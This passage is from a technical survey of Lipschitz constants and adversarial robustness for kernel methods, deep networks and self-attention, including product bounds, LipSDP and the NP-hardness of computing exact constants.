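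The condition on the slope seems to matter in practice. Bombari and colleagues compared the activations $\tanh(t)$ and $t^2$ on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sensitivity was much higher with $\tanh$, and on the synthetic data it levelled off as they added features, whereas with $t^2$ it kept falling. Sensitivity depends on slopes near the data, so $t^2$ gave less sensitive models even though it is not globally Lipschitz and $\tanh$ has Lipschitz constant 1.

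*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives an exact formula for the error of adversarially trained random features models under attack. The formula holds in the limit where the input dimension, the number of features and the number of data points grow in proportion. The true relationship is linear with unit slope, and the activation is a shifted ReLU. Without an attacker, the error is lowest with infinitely many features, but under attack, adding features often increases it. The attack also moves the peak in error from $D=n$ to a larger number of features.

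In the plotted cases with three data points per input, the trained model does worse under attacks of size 1 or more than one that always predicts zero. But an attack of size 1 can change even the true function by 1, its standard deviation over the data, so no accurate model could withstand it.

### Experiments on trained models

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found the opposite trend for ordinary training. They attacked random-feature classifiers on small images of clothes, digits and Japanese characters. Classifiers with Gaussian-kernel features became steadily more robust as the number of features grew. With enough features, they were often more robust than a fully connected or small convolutional network.

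Yadav and colleagues say that this casts doubt on whether Hassani and Javanmard's result holds in practice. Both studies may be right, because their settings differ. Yadav and colleagues trained classifiers on images with a ridge penalty and without an attacker, while Hassani and Javanmard analysed regression on normally distributed inputs with an attacker present during training. The experiments also don't contradict the theorem of Bombari and colleagues. Robustness can improve with more features and still level off at a poor value, and the theorem assumes an exact fit to noisy labels, which a ridge penalty avoids.

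With features for the Laplace kernel, attacks that follow the gradient often failed, but an attack that estimates slopes by comparing outputs at nearby inputs reduced accuracy much further. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the heavy-tailed Cauchy weights. A feature with a very large weight oscillates so fast that its slope at one point is a poor predictor of its behavior a short distance away. As with tree ensembles, a failed gradient attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness. When Yadav and colleagues trained these classifiers with squared error, adding features did not reliably help.

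They also tested full kernel methods, the infinite-width counterparts of these models, and found that results depended heavily on how the coefficients were fitted. On the Japanese characters, with changes of up to $40/255$ per pixel, a Gaussian kernel classifier kept an accuracy of 73.4% when trained with the logistic loss, 12.5% with squared error, and 16.2% as a support vector machine. The researchers tuned the kernel width separately for each method, so the loss may not explain the whole gap. The logistic version was also less accurate on unaltered images. All these figures come from attacks, not certificates, so the true robustness may be lower.

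Other results from the same study show that the Lipschitz constant of the features is a poor guide to robustness by itself. The classifiers became more robust when the kernel was made narrower, which increases $\gamma$, and less robust when it was made smoother, which reduces the constant in the Matérn family. This is possibly because a classifier with a very narrow kernel classifies each input almost entirely by its nearest training example. The decision boundary then runs about halfway between examples of different classes, as far from both as it can be, although the scores may be steep relative to their size.

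Ridge regularization had little effect on the robustness of kernel methods unless the penalty was very large, and then it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. This is less surprising given that the penalty shrinks both the margins and the Lipschitz bound, and the certified radius depends only on their ratio.

### Two ways to gain robustness

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) proposes training against changes to the features instead of the input. For squared error or any other loss that grows with the size of the residual, the attacker's best move has an exact solution. If the features can move by a distance $\rho$, the worst residual is

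$$|y-\phi(x)^\top\beta|+\rho\,\|\beta\|_2 ,$$

so the training penalizes large readout weights directly. A Lipschitz constant for the features turns this into protection against changes to the input. An input change of length $\varepsilon$ moves the features by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,\varepsilon$, so for the Gaussian kernel $\rho=\gamma\varepsilon$ is enough. The protection may be more than necessary, because many movements of the features do not correspond to any input.

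Harris considers attacks that change only a few inputs, possibly by a lot. If each random unit reads only $q$ of the $d$ inputs, as neurons do in some brain areas, changing one input affects only about a fraction $q/d$ of the features. A cosine feature can change by at most $2\sqrt{2/D}$, so the whole feature vector moves by at most about $2\sqrt{2q/d}$, however large the change to that input. For $q=1$ and $d=100$ this is 0.28, compared with 2.8 if every unit reads every input. With $q=1$ the model is additive, and larger $q$ allows interactions between inputs. The output can still change by up to $\|\beta\|_2$ times the distance the feature vector moves, and an attacker who changes every input slightly can still affect all the features.

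## Deep networks: multiplying the constants of the layers

A feed-forward network with standard activations is Lipschitz whatever its weights, so the last of the four arguments holds. Deng and colleagues apply the composition rule layer by layer, and every layer in their formula has a finite constant. Multiplying these constants gives an upper bound on the network's constant, called the product bound, but in deep networks it can be thousands of times larger than the true constant. Self-attention and layer normalization, which Deng and colleagues do not consider, are not Lipschitz in their basic forms.

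### The product bound

Write the network with $K$ weight matrices, the last of which holds the readout weights:

$$f(x)=W_K\,\rho\big(W_{K-1}\cdots\rho(W_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_{K-1}\big)+b_K .$$

Start with two inputs a distance $r$ apart. The first matrix moves them at most $\|W_1\|r$ apart, where $\|W_1\|$ is its spectral norm, and the shift $b_1$ changes nothing. If the activation $\rho$ has slope at most $s$, each entry of the difference grows by a factor of at most $s$, and so does its length. Repeating this for every layer gives

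$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le s^{K-1}\prod_{k=1}^K\|W_k\| .$$

For ReLU, $s=1$, so three matrices with norms 2, 3 and 1.5 give a bound of 9.

| Activation | Formula | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,t)$ | 1 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-t})$ | 1/4 |
| Tanh | $(e^t-e^{-t})/(e^t+e^{-t})$ | 1 |
| GELU | $t\,\Psi(t)$, with $\Psi$ the normal distribution function | about 1.13 |
| Softmax | $e^{z_i}/\sum_je^{z_j}$ | 1/2 |

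The first four constants are the steepest slopes of the curves. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, is steepest at $t=\sqrt2$, where its slope is about 1.129. A program that assumes a constant of 1 for every activation therefore returns an invalid bound for GELU networks. With 12 GELU layers, its bound would be too small by a factor of about 4.3.

For the sigmoid, the same assumption gives a valid but loose bound. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, give the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* corrects to 1/4. Over ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the bound about a million times larger.

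Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities $s_1,\dots,s_n$. Its matrix of partial derivatives has $s_i(1-s_i)$ on the diagonal and $-s_is_j$ elsewhere. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to $2s_i(1-s_i)$, which is at most $\tfrac12$. Because the matrix is symmetric, its spectral norm is also at most $\tfrac12$. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that $\tfrac12$ is the exact constant in every $p$-norm. Most earlier papers had used 1, and one had reported $\tfrac14$, which is too small.

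The product bound goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy and co-workers introduced the term "adversarial example". To explain why such examples exist, they calculated a bound for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. If the two highest scores differ by 10, this product gives a certified radius of about 0.000009. Scaman and Virmaux later obtained a bound of 36 million for AlexNet with different weights.

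Szegedy and co-workers note that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, though a large one does not prove that they exist. A small bound rules them out only if the margins are not small as well.

### Convolutions, pooling and residual connections

A convolution slides a small list of weights, the kernel, along a signal or across an image. It is a linear map, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its matrix, which can exceed the Euclidean norm of the kernel. For example, the kernel $(-1,2,-1)$ has Euclidean norm $\sqrt6\approx2.4$. On the alternating signal $1,-1,1,-1,\dots$ every output away from the ends is $4$ or $-4$, so for long signals the spectral norm is close to 4.

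In general, a convolution multiplies each frequency of a signal by its own factor, and its norm is the largest of these factors. With several channels, such as the colours of an image, each factor becomes a matrix. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* computes the norm in this way. *Parseval Networks* (2017) instead treats the convolution as an ordinary matrix applied to overlapping windows of the signal. Windows of width 3 copy each entry up to three times, which can lengthen a change by a factor of $\sqrt3$. For the kernel above, this gives a bound of $\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt6\approx4.2$.

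Scaman and Virmaux estimate the norm without writing out the huge matrix $M$. The gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|_2^2$ is $M^\top Mx$, which standard software can calculate for any linear layer. Their method starts from a random $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with this gradient, rescaled to length 1, so that $x$ approaches the direction that $M$ stretches most.

Max-pooling replaces each window of entries with its largest entry. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 only if the windows do not overlap, though *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and Scaman and Virmaux both give it as 1. AlexNet's pooling windows are 3 by 3 and move in steps of 2, so a single entry can belong to four windows. If it is the largest in all four, raising it by $\delta$ raises four outputs by $\delta$, which moves the layer's output by a Euclidean distance of $2\delta$. The constant of such a layer is 2, and AlexNet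 has three of them, so its product bound must be multiplied by 8.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x+G(x)$. By the sum rule, its constant is at most $1+\mathrm{Lip}(G)$, as *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) also states. Multiplying this bound over 50 consecutive blocks gives $1.1^{50}\approx117$ if every branch $G$ has constant 0.1, and $2^{50}\approx10^{15}$ if every branch has constant 1. The bound can be loose because $x$ and $G(x)$ can partly cancel. For example, the branch $G(x)=-x/2$ gives a block with constant $\tfrac12$, but the bound is $\tfrac32$.

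Scaman and Virmaux extend the product bound to any network that software can differentiate. Their algorithm, AutoLip, goes through the calculation step by step. For each step $k$ it computes

$$L_k=\sum_ic_{ki}L_i ,$$

where $L_i$ is the bound for an earlier step that feeds into step $k$, and $c_{ki}$ is the largest slope of step $k$ with respect to that earlier result. For the function $\ln(1+e^{x/2})+|x/2-\omega\sin x|$ with $\omega\ge0$, the first term contributes $\tfrac12$ and the second $\tfrac12+\omega$. The total, $1+\omega$, is the exact constant.

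The method requires every $c_{ki}$ to be finite. This holds for multiplication by a fixed weight, but it can fail for the product of two results that both depend on the input, as in self-attention, because the slope of $uv$ with respect to $u$ is $v$, which may be unbounded.

### Why the bound is too large

A network with two hidden units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ and has Lipschitz constant 1. Its first matrix is a column with entries $1$ and $-1$, and its second is a row with the same entries. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Composing ten copies still gives $x$, but the bound is $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Merging the adjacent matrices of neighbouring copies does not change the bound, because each merged matrix has norm 2.

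The bound is too large because it allows both hidden units to be on at once. For any $x\neq0$ only one of them is on, and the path through that unit has slope 1.

For a general ReLU network, the matrix of slopes at an input (away from kinks) is

$$W_KD_{K-1}W_{K-1}\cdots D_1W_1 ,$$

where each $D_k$ is diagonal, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. To reach the product bound, the direction that $W_1$ stretches most must come out of $D_1$ pointing in the direction that $W_2$ stretches most, and so on through the whole network. Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much is lost when these directions are random and the layers are wide. Even with the most favourable choice of which units are on, only a fraction $1/\pi$ survives each activation layer. If every matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, the product bound for five matrices is then too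 large by a factor of at least about $\pi^4\approx97$.

They also measured the gap in trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer. The networks had only two inputs, so a grid search could find the steepest slope almost exactly.

| Layers | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

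As depth increased from 4 to 10 layers, the bound grew almost 600-fold, while the steepest slope grew less than threefold. Most of the bound's growth therefore came from the method of calculation rather than the networks. Grid search is impossible with many inputs, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so nobody knows the ratio of the bound to the steepest slope for AlexNet.

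### Does weight regularization supply a bound?

Deng and colleagues say that L1 or L2 regularization often supplies the bound on each layer's linear part. L1 regularization adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 adds one proportional to the sum of their squares. As with random features, each network is Lipschitz even without regularization, so regularization matters only if we want one bound for every network that a training procedure might return.

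Suppose that training minimizes

$$\text{loss}+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\|W_k\|_F^2 ,$$

where the squared Frobenius norm $\|W_k\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. With all weights and shifts at zero the penalty vanishes, and the cost is some number $\ell_0$. Any solution that costs no more satisfies $\sum_k\|W_k\|_F^2\le\ell_0/\lambda$, because the loss is never negative. A matrix's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm, and the product of $K$ non-negative numbers is at most the $K$-th power of their average. Hence

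$$\prod_{k=1}^K\|W_k\|\le\Big(\frac{\ell_0}{\lambda K}\Big)^{K/2}.$$

L2 regularization thus limits the slope without a further assumption, whereas a smoothness penalty on an additive model needs one. But the limit is usually too large to be useful. A classifier with ten classes and zero weights gives every class the same probability, so $\ell_0=\ln10\approx2.3$. With $\lambda=0.0005$ and $K=10$, the bound is $460^5\approx2\times10^{13}$. If the highest score leads by 10, the certified radius is about $3\times10^{-13}$. For an L1 penalty, the same steps give the exponent $K$ instead of $K/2$, which raises the bound to about $4\times10^{26}$.

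For a single linear layer with the same $\lambda$, the L2 bound is only 68. Depth weakens the guarantee because many moderate norms can multiply to a large product while adding little to the penalty. The norms of ten matrices with spectral norm 1.6 multiply to about 110. If each matrix stretches only one direction, the total penalty is about 0.013. A single matrix with norm 110 would have a penalty of at least 6, more than the entire loss at zero weights.

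Measurements also suggest that the size of the weights and the product of their norms behave differently. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) tracked both during training and found that the product of the spectral norms correlated closely with the gap between test and training error, but the L2 norm of the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, which is why the paper's complexity measure accounts for the margins.

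### Normalization layers

With batch normalization, common in image classifiers, rescaling a unit's incoming weights doesn't change the function the network computes. During training, batch normalization divides each unit's output by that output's standard deviation over a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a trained number $\gamma$. If we divide all of a unit's incoming weights by 10, the standard deviation also falls by a factor of 10, so the normalized output stays the same. The L2 penalty on those weights falls by a factor of 100, but the network's Lipschitz constant doesn't change.

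After training, a batch normalization layer multiplies each unit's output by $\gamma/s$, where $\gamma$ is a learned scale and $s$ is the unit's stored standard deviation. A valid product bound has to include the layer's largest $|\gamma|/s$, which can be large if a unit's output hardly varied during training. For example, $s=0.01$ gives a factor of $100|\gamma|$. To avoid division by zero, software adds a small number $\epsilon$, often 0.00001, to the variance. With that value, the factor is at most $|\gamma|/\sqrt\epsilon\approx316|\gamma|$, so the layer is Lipschitz. But even if no $|\gamma|$ exceeds 1, every such layer can multiply the bound from regularization by up to 316.

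Layer normalization, which most transformers use in some form, takes the mean and the variance over the entries of one vector $z$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\frac{z-\mathrm{mean}(z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z)+\epsilon}} ,$$

usually followed by trained multipliers and shifts. The divisor depends on the current input, so this map is not linear even after training. For the vector $(t,-t)$, the mean is 0 and the variance is $t^2$. Without $\epsilon$, the output is $(1,-1)$ for every positive $t$ and $(-1,1)$ for every negative $t$. It jumps at 0 like a step activation, and the Lipschitz constant is infinite. With $\epsilon$, the first entry is $t/\sqrt{t^2+\epsilon}$, whose slope at 0 is $1/\sqrt\epsilon\approx316$.

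For longer vectors, the layer magnifies a small change by up to $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z)+\epsilon}$. This factor is about 1 when the entries have a standard deviation of 1, and reaches 316 only when all entries are equal. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* described the same effect for an older layer, $x/(\epsilon+\|x\|^2)^\kappa$ with $\kappa$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1. That layer's Lipschitz bound, $\epsilon^{-\kappa}$, also goes to infinity as $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

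### Self-attention multiplies inputs by inputs

Self-attention takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on how well the tokens match. In the simplest case every token is a single number, and the new value of token $i$ is

$$f_i=\sum_jP_{ij}x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_ix_j}}{\sum_ke^{x_ix_k}} .$$

In a real transformer, the tokens are vectors, and trained matrices map each token to a query, a key and a value. The score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by a constant. The softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging the values. It has Lipschitz constant $\tfrac12$, so it does not cause the problem.

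*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation is not Lipschitz in any $p$-norm. A case with three tokens shows why. Let the first token be a small number $t$, and the second and third be $R$ and $-R$.

At $t=0$ all three scores for the first token are 0, so each weight is $\tfrac13$ and the average is 0. If we raise $t$ slightly, the scores become approximately $0$, $tR$ and $-tR$. To first order, the weight on $R$ rises by $tR/3$ and the weight on $-R$ falls by the same amount. This moves the average by $2tR^2/3$. The first token's own value also rises by $t$, which contributes $t/3$. The slope at $t=0$ is therefore

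$$\frac13+\frac{2R^2}{3},$$

which has no upper limit. One factor of $R$ comes from the scores and the other from the values. For example, with $R=100$ and $t=0.01$ the exact average is about 57.5. Moving one token by 0.01 has moved the output by 57.5.

For $N$ numbers of any size, Kim and colleagues get the same result with the variance of the tokens in place of $2R^2/3$ and $1/N$ in place of $\tfrac13$. They point out that training may become unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large. Adding trained shifts to the queries and keys does not remove the problem.

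### Bounds on a limited range of inputs

A bound returns if the tokens cannot be arbitrarily large. Suppose that every $x_j$ lies between $-r$ and $r$ and that we change each by at most a small $\delta$. The output $f_i$ then changes for three reasons. The values change, which moves the average by at most $\delta$. The scores change because $x_i$ does, which moves it by at most $\delta$ times the weighted variance of the tokens, and this variance is at most $r^2$. The scores also change because the other factor, $x_j$, does. This moves the average by at most $r\delta$ times the tokens' average distance from their weighted mean, which is at most $r$. In total, when we measure changes by their largest entry,

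$$\mathrm{Lip}_\infty(f)\le1+2r^2 .$$

This bound is 3 for $r=1$ and 20,001 for $r=100$. The steps also work for vectors if we measure a change by the largest distance any token moves. If the score is $x_i\cdot Ax_j$, the values are the tokens themselves, and every token has length at most $r$, then the bound is $1+2\|A\|r^2$.

The number of tokens does not matter in these norms, but it does in the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence. All $N$ outputs may copy the same token, and moving that token by $\delta$ then moves the output by $\sqrt N\delta$ in that norm. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* cites Castin, Ablin and Peyré for sharper bounds on a limited domain, including for masked attention, in which a token can attend only to some of the others.

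The restriction to bounded inputs is mild for language models. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that their input space is finite in practice and therefore bounded. The paper also says that a transformer is not globally Lipschitz because self-attention isn't, but this does not follow for the many transformers that apply layer normalization to each token just before attention. In these, a block computes $x+\mathrm{Att}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. Before any trained multipliers, a normalized token with $D$ entries has length at most $\sqrt D$, however large the original was. The attention layer therefore receives only tokens in a fixed ball, where its constant is finite. With $\epsilon>0$ the normalization also has a finite constant, so the whole block does too.

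If $D=1{,}000$, the values equal the tokens, and the scores are dot products divided by $\sqrt D$, the bound is about 64 for attention and 316 for normalization, or about 20,000 for one block. Multiplying the bounds for twelve such blocks in a row gives more than $10^{51}$. As with regularization, the network is Lipschitz, but we can learn almost nothing from the bound about how it behaves.

### Changing the attention formula

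Kim and colleagues also propose a form of attention that is Lipschitz on the whole space. It replaces the dot product in the score with the negative squared distance between query and key, so tokens far apart hardly influence each other. In the example with tokens $t$, $R$ and $-R$, with unnormalized weights $e^{-(x_i-x_j)^2}$, the slopes at $t=0$ are as follows.

| $R$ | Dot-product attention | Distance-based attention |
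|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.0 |

The slope in the last column does not exceed 1.7 for any $R$. With more tokens it can be larger, because many distant tokens can have substantial weight together even if each has very little. About $N$ tokens at distance $R$ matter as long as $Ne^{-R^2}$ is not small, so $R^2$ can be as large as roughly $\ln N$. This matches the bounds of Kim and colleagues, which grow no faster than $\log N$ in the largest-entry norm and $\sqrt N\log N$ in the Euclidean norm. The queries and keys must use the same trained matrix, because distance-based attention with different matrices is not Lipschitz in general.

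Another variant, scaled cosine similarity attention, divides the queries and keys by their lengths, so no score can exceed a fixed limit. Nair uses the exact constant of softmax to improve an earlier Lipschitz bound for this variant. The new bound still contains the square of the number of tokens, which is a million for 1,000 tokens. It also requires a limit on the values, which is missing from Nair's formula because the values are not normalized. A small change in a query shifts some weight from one value to another, so if those values can be arbitrarily far apart, the output can move arbitrarily far. Normalizing the values as well removes this problem.

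## Finding the constant of a trained network

The Lipschitz constant that a study reports for a trained network may be the exact constant, an upper bound such as the product bound, or a lower bound, which is usually the largest gradient norm that a search has found. Robustness certificates need the exact constant or an upper bound.

A lower bound can be far below the true constant. Suppose a score has slope 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, except on a stretch of length 0.001, where the slope is 1,000. There is about a 90% chance that a hundred random inputs all miss that stretch, in which case the search gives a constant of 1. If the score is $-0.5$ just before the stretch, a certificate based on this constant has a radius of 0.5, but moving the input by 0.001 makes the score positive.

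### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, by a reduction from a quadratic optimization problem on the corners of a cube. A similar reduction from the maximum cut problem shows why the computation is hard. A maximum cut of a graph with $n$ nodes is a division of the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, and finding one is NP-hard.

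To turn the graph into a network, use one input for each edge and one for each node. Give node $i$ a vector $w_i$ with a 1 at its own input, a 1 or $-1$ at each of its edges, and zeros elsewhere. The two ends of an edge get opposite signs. The network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i\cdot x| ,$$

with two ReLU units for each absolute value. Away from the kinks its gradient is $\sum_is_iw_i$, where $s_i$ is the sign of $w_i\cdot x$. Every combination of signs occurs at some input, because the vectors $w_i$ are linearly independent. Each combination divides the nodes into two groups. An edge between the groups contributes an entry of size 2 to the gradient, an edge within a group contributes 0, and each node contributes an entry of size 1. Hence

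$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2=n+4\times(\text{maximum cut}).$$

For a triangle, the maximum cut crosses two of the three edges, so the constant is $\sqrt{3+8}\approx3.32$. An algorithm that could find the constant of every such network would also find the maximum cut of every graph.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant closely is hard. In *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, Li, Liu and You (2026) study optimization problems from control engineering, but the function in their main proof has the form $M_1\mathrm{ReLU}(M_2x)$, which is a two-layer ReLU network with several outputs. They prove that approximating its Euclidean Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor below $\sqrt{17/16}\approx1.03$ is NP-hard.

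Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend the hardness of computing the exact constant to every $p$-norm. However, if all weights after the first layer are non-negative, the network computes a convex function, and its constant for the sum of absolute changes can be computed in polynomial time.

This is because a convex function is steepest far from the origin. Its largest slope along input $j$ is the slope it approaches as $x_j$ grows, which equals the output of the network without its shifts at the unit vector $e_j$. We can therefore find the constant by evaluating that network at $e_j$ and $-e_j$ for every input. This gives a constant of 2 for the triangle network, which is convex, although its Euclidean counterpart is NP-hard to compute for general graphs. The exception is of limited use for classifiers,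 because a certificate depends on the difference between two scores, which is usually not convex even when both scores are.

### Three layers, or a single input

Approximating the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer network within any factor is NP-hard. This follows from a 2025 result by Froese and co-workers that deciding whether a two-layer network ever has a positive output is NP-hard. Adding one ReLU to the output of a two-layer network gives a three-layer network. If the original output is never positive, the new network always returns 0 and has Lipschitz constant 0. Otherwise its constant is positive. An approximation within any factor must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would determine whether the two-layer network ever has a positive output.

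In the 2026 paper, Froese and colleagues give a construction that needs few inputs. They start with a graph whose nodes have $k$ colours and ask whether it contains $k$ nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The network has one input per colour and adds up two kinds of spikes:

- For each colour, a spike reaches 1 when the input equals the number of a node with that colour.
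- For each pair of colours, a spike reaches 1 when the sum of the two inputs belongs to an edge.

With three colours there are six terms, each between 0 and 1. Their sum reaches 6 if the graph contains the target triangle. Otherwise, at least one term is 0 at every input, so the sum is at most 5. Subtracting 5 gives a two-layer network whose output is positive somewhere only if the triangle exists.

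Finding the constant of a deep network is not easy even when the network has a single input. For a spline, it is enough to check the knots and turning points, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $n$ units has at most $n$ kinks. But depth can multiply the kinks. The tent function $2\min(x,1-x)$ needs two ReLU units and maps each half of the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole interval, so composing 30 copies of it gives more than a billion straight pieces.

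Li and colleagues use this folding to give each true-or-false assignment of a logic problem its own piece, and prove that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the constant within a factor below $22/21$ unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues prove the stronger result that approximation within any factor is NP-hard for networks with one input and unlimited depth. In their network, the early layers extract the digits of the input, which encode a choice of nodes or variables, and the later layers check whether that choice is a solution.

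### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Some results in this field assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that there is a number $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ in the worst case. This is stronger than P ≠ NP. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that it is false. OpenAI's algorithm takes time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

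apart from a polynomial factor, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. The exponent grows more slowly than any multiple of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has a different origin, an internal Claude model, but refutes the same hypothesis. P versus NP remains open, so NP-hardness means what it did before.

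Jordan and Dimakis assumed the hypothesis when they proved in 2020 that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the constant within a factor of $d^{1-c}$, for any $c>0$, where $d$ is the size of the network's description. The theorem covers the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them. Zuckerman proved in 2006 that approximating this problem within nearly the same factor is NP-hard, so the theorem needs only P ≠ NP. Froese and colleagues also describe it as an NP-hardness result.

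Froese and colleagues' own running-time bounds do lose their support, because they were derived from the hypothesis. The obvious exact method lists every linear piece of the network and picks the longest gradient, which takes time of about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for $\ell$ layers of width $n$ and $d$ inputs. For three layers of width 50, the formula gives about 6 million for two inputs and $10^{34}$ for ten. According to the bounds, no algorithm can substantially improve on the way $d$ enters the exponent.

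| Claim about ReLU networks | Assumption needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for the exact constant, two layers | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time approximation within any factor, three layers | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time approximation within any factor, one input and unlimited depth | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $d$, for a fixed number of layers | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Unsupported, may still be true |
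| No algorithm in which $d$ affects only a separate factor and not the exponent | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands, with less support for the assumption |

FPT ≠ W[1] in the last row is a conjecture about problems that are easy when one quantity is small. It followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the refutation does not disprove it.

The new algorithms do not help calculate Lipschitz constants in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the standard method in today's SAT solvers. In an earlier post, Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling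 salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating the problem of finding a network's Lipschitz constant would probably add too many as well.

### Better upper bounds

NP-hardness rules out a fast method that is accurate for every network, but a fast method may still give good bounds for many networks. The product bound ignores how the layers fit together. SeqLip, a method by Scaman and Virmaux, takes neighbouring matrices in pairs and finds the on-off pattern of the activation layer between them that maximises how much the pair stretches its input. It then multiplies these maximum values. Each middle matrix belongs to two pairs, so SeqLip splits its stretching evenly between them to avoid counting it twice.

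For layers of up to 20 units, a computer can try all the patterns, up to about a million per layer. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the best pattern wherever they could check. But gradient ascent can miss the best pattern and return a number that is too small, so its result is an estimate and not a valid bound.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and co-workers introduced in 2019, considers all layers together. Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The values entering hidden unit $i$ then differ by some $\Delta v_i$, and the values leaving it by some $\Delta z_i$. The slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so $\Delta z_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_i$, and

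$$\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\ge0 .$$

LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers $t_i$ and the smallest $L$ such that

$$\|W_2\Delta z\|_2^2+2\sum_it_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\le L^2\|\Delta x\|_2^2$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, with $\Delta v=W_1\Delta x$. In the actual network the sum is never negative, so the output changes by at most $L\|\Delta x\|_2$. The inequality is quadratic, and it holds for all vectors exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the best multipliers under such a condition is a semidefinite program, for which reliable solvers exist.

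For $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, setting both multipliers to 1 turns the left-hand side into

$$\Delta x^2-(\Delta x-\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2 ,$$

which is at most $\Delta x^2$. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant, 1, where the product bound is 2.

The original paper also proposed a tighter version that compares hidden units with each other, but Pauli and co-workers pointed out in 2021 that it is invalid. It assumes that $\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2$. Suppose the input to one unit rises from 0 to 1 and the input to another from $-1$ to 0. Both inputs rise by 1, so $\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2=0$, but only the first unit's output changes.

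LipSDP is slow for large networks because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. Each step of a standard solver takes time that grows roughly with the fourth power of that number, so doubling the network makes a step about 16 times slower. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, works through the layers one at a time. It starts with the identity matrix, $M_0=I$, and computes

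$$M_k=2T_k-T_kW_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top T_k ,$$

where the diagonal matrix $T_k$ holds the multipliers for layer $k$. If every $M_k$ is positive definite, then $\Delta z_k^\top M_k\Delta z_k\le\|\Delta x\|_2^2$ at every layer. The final bound $L$ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_KM_{K-1}^{-1}W_K^\top$.

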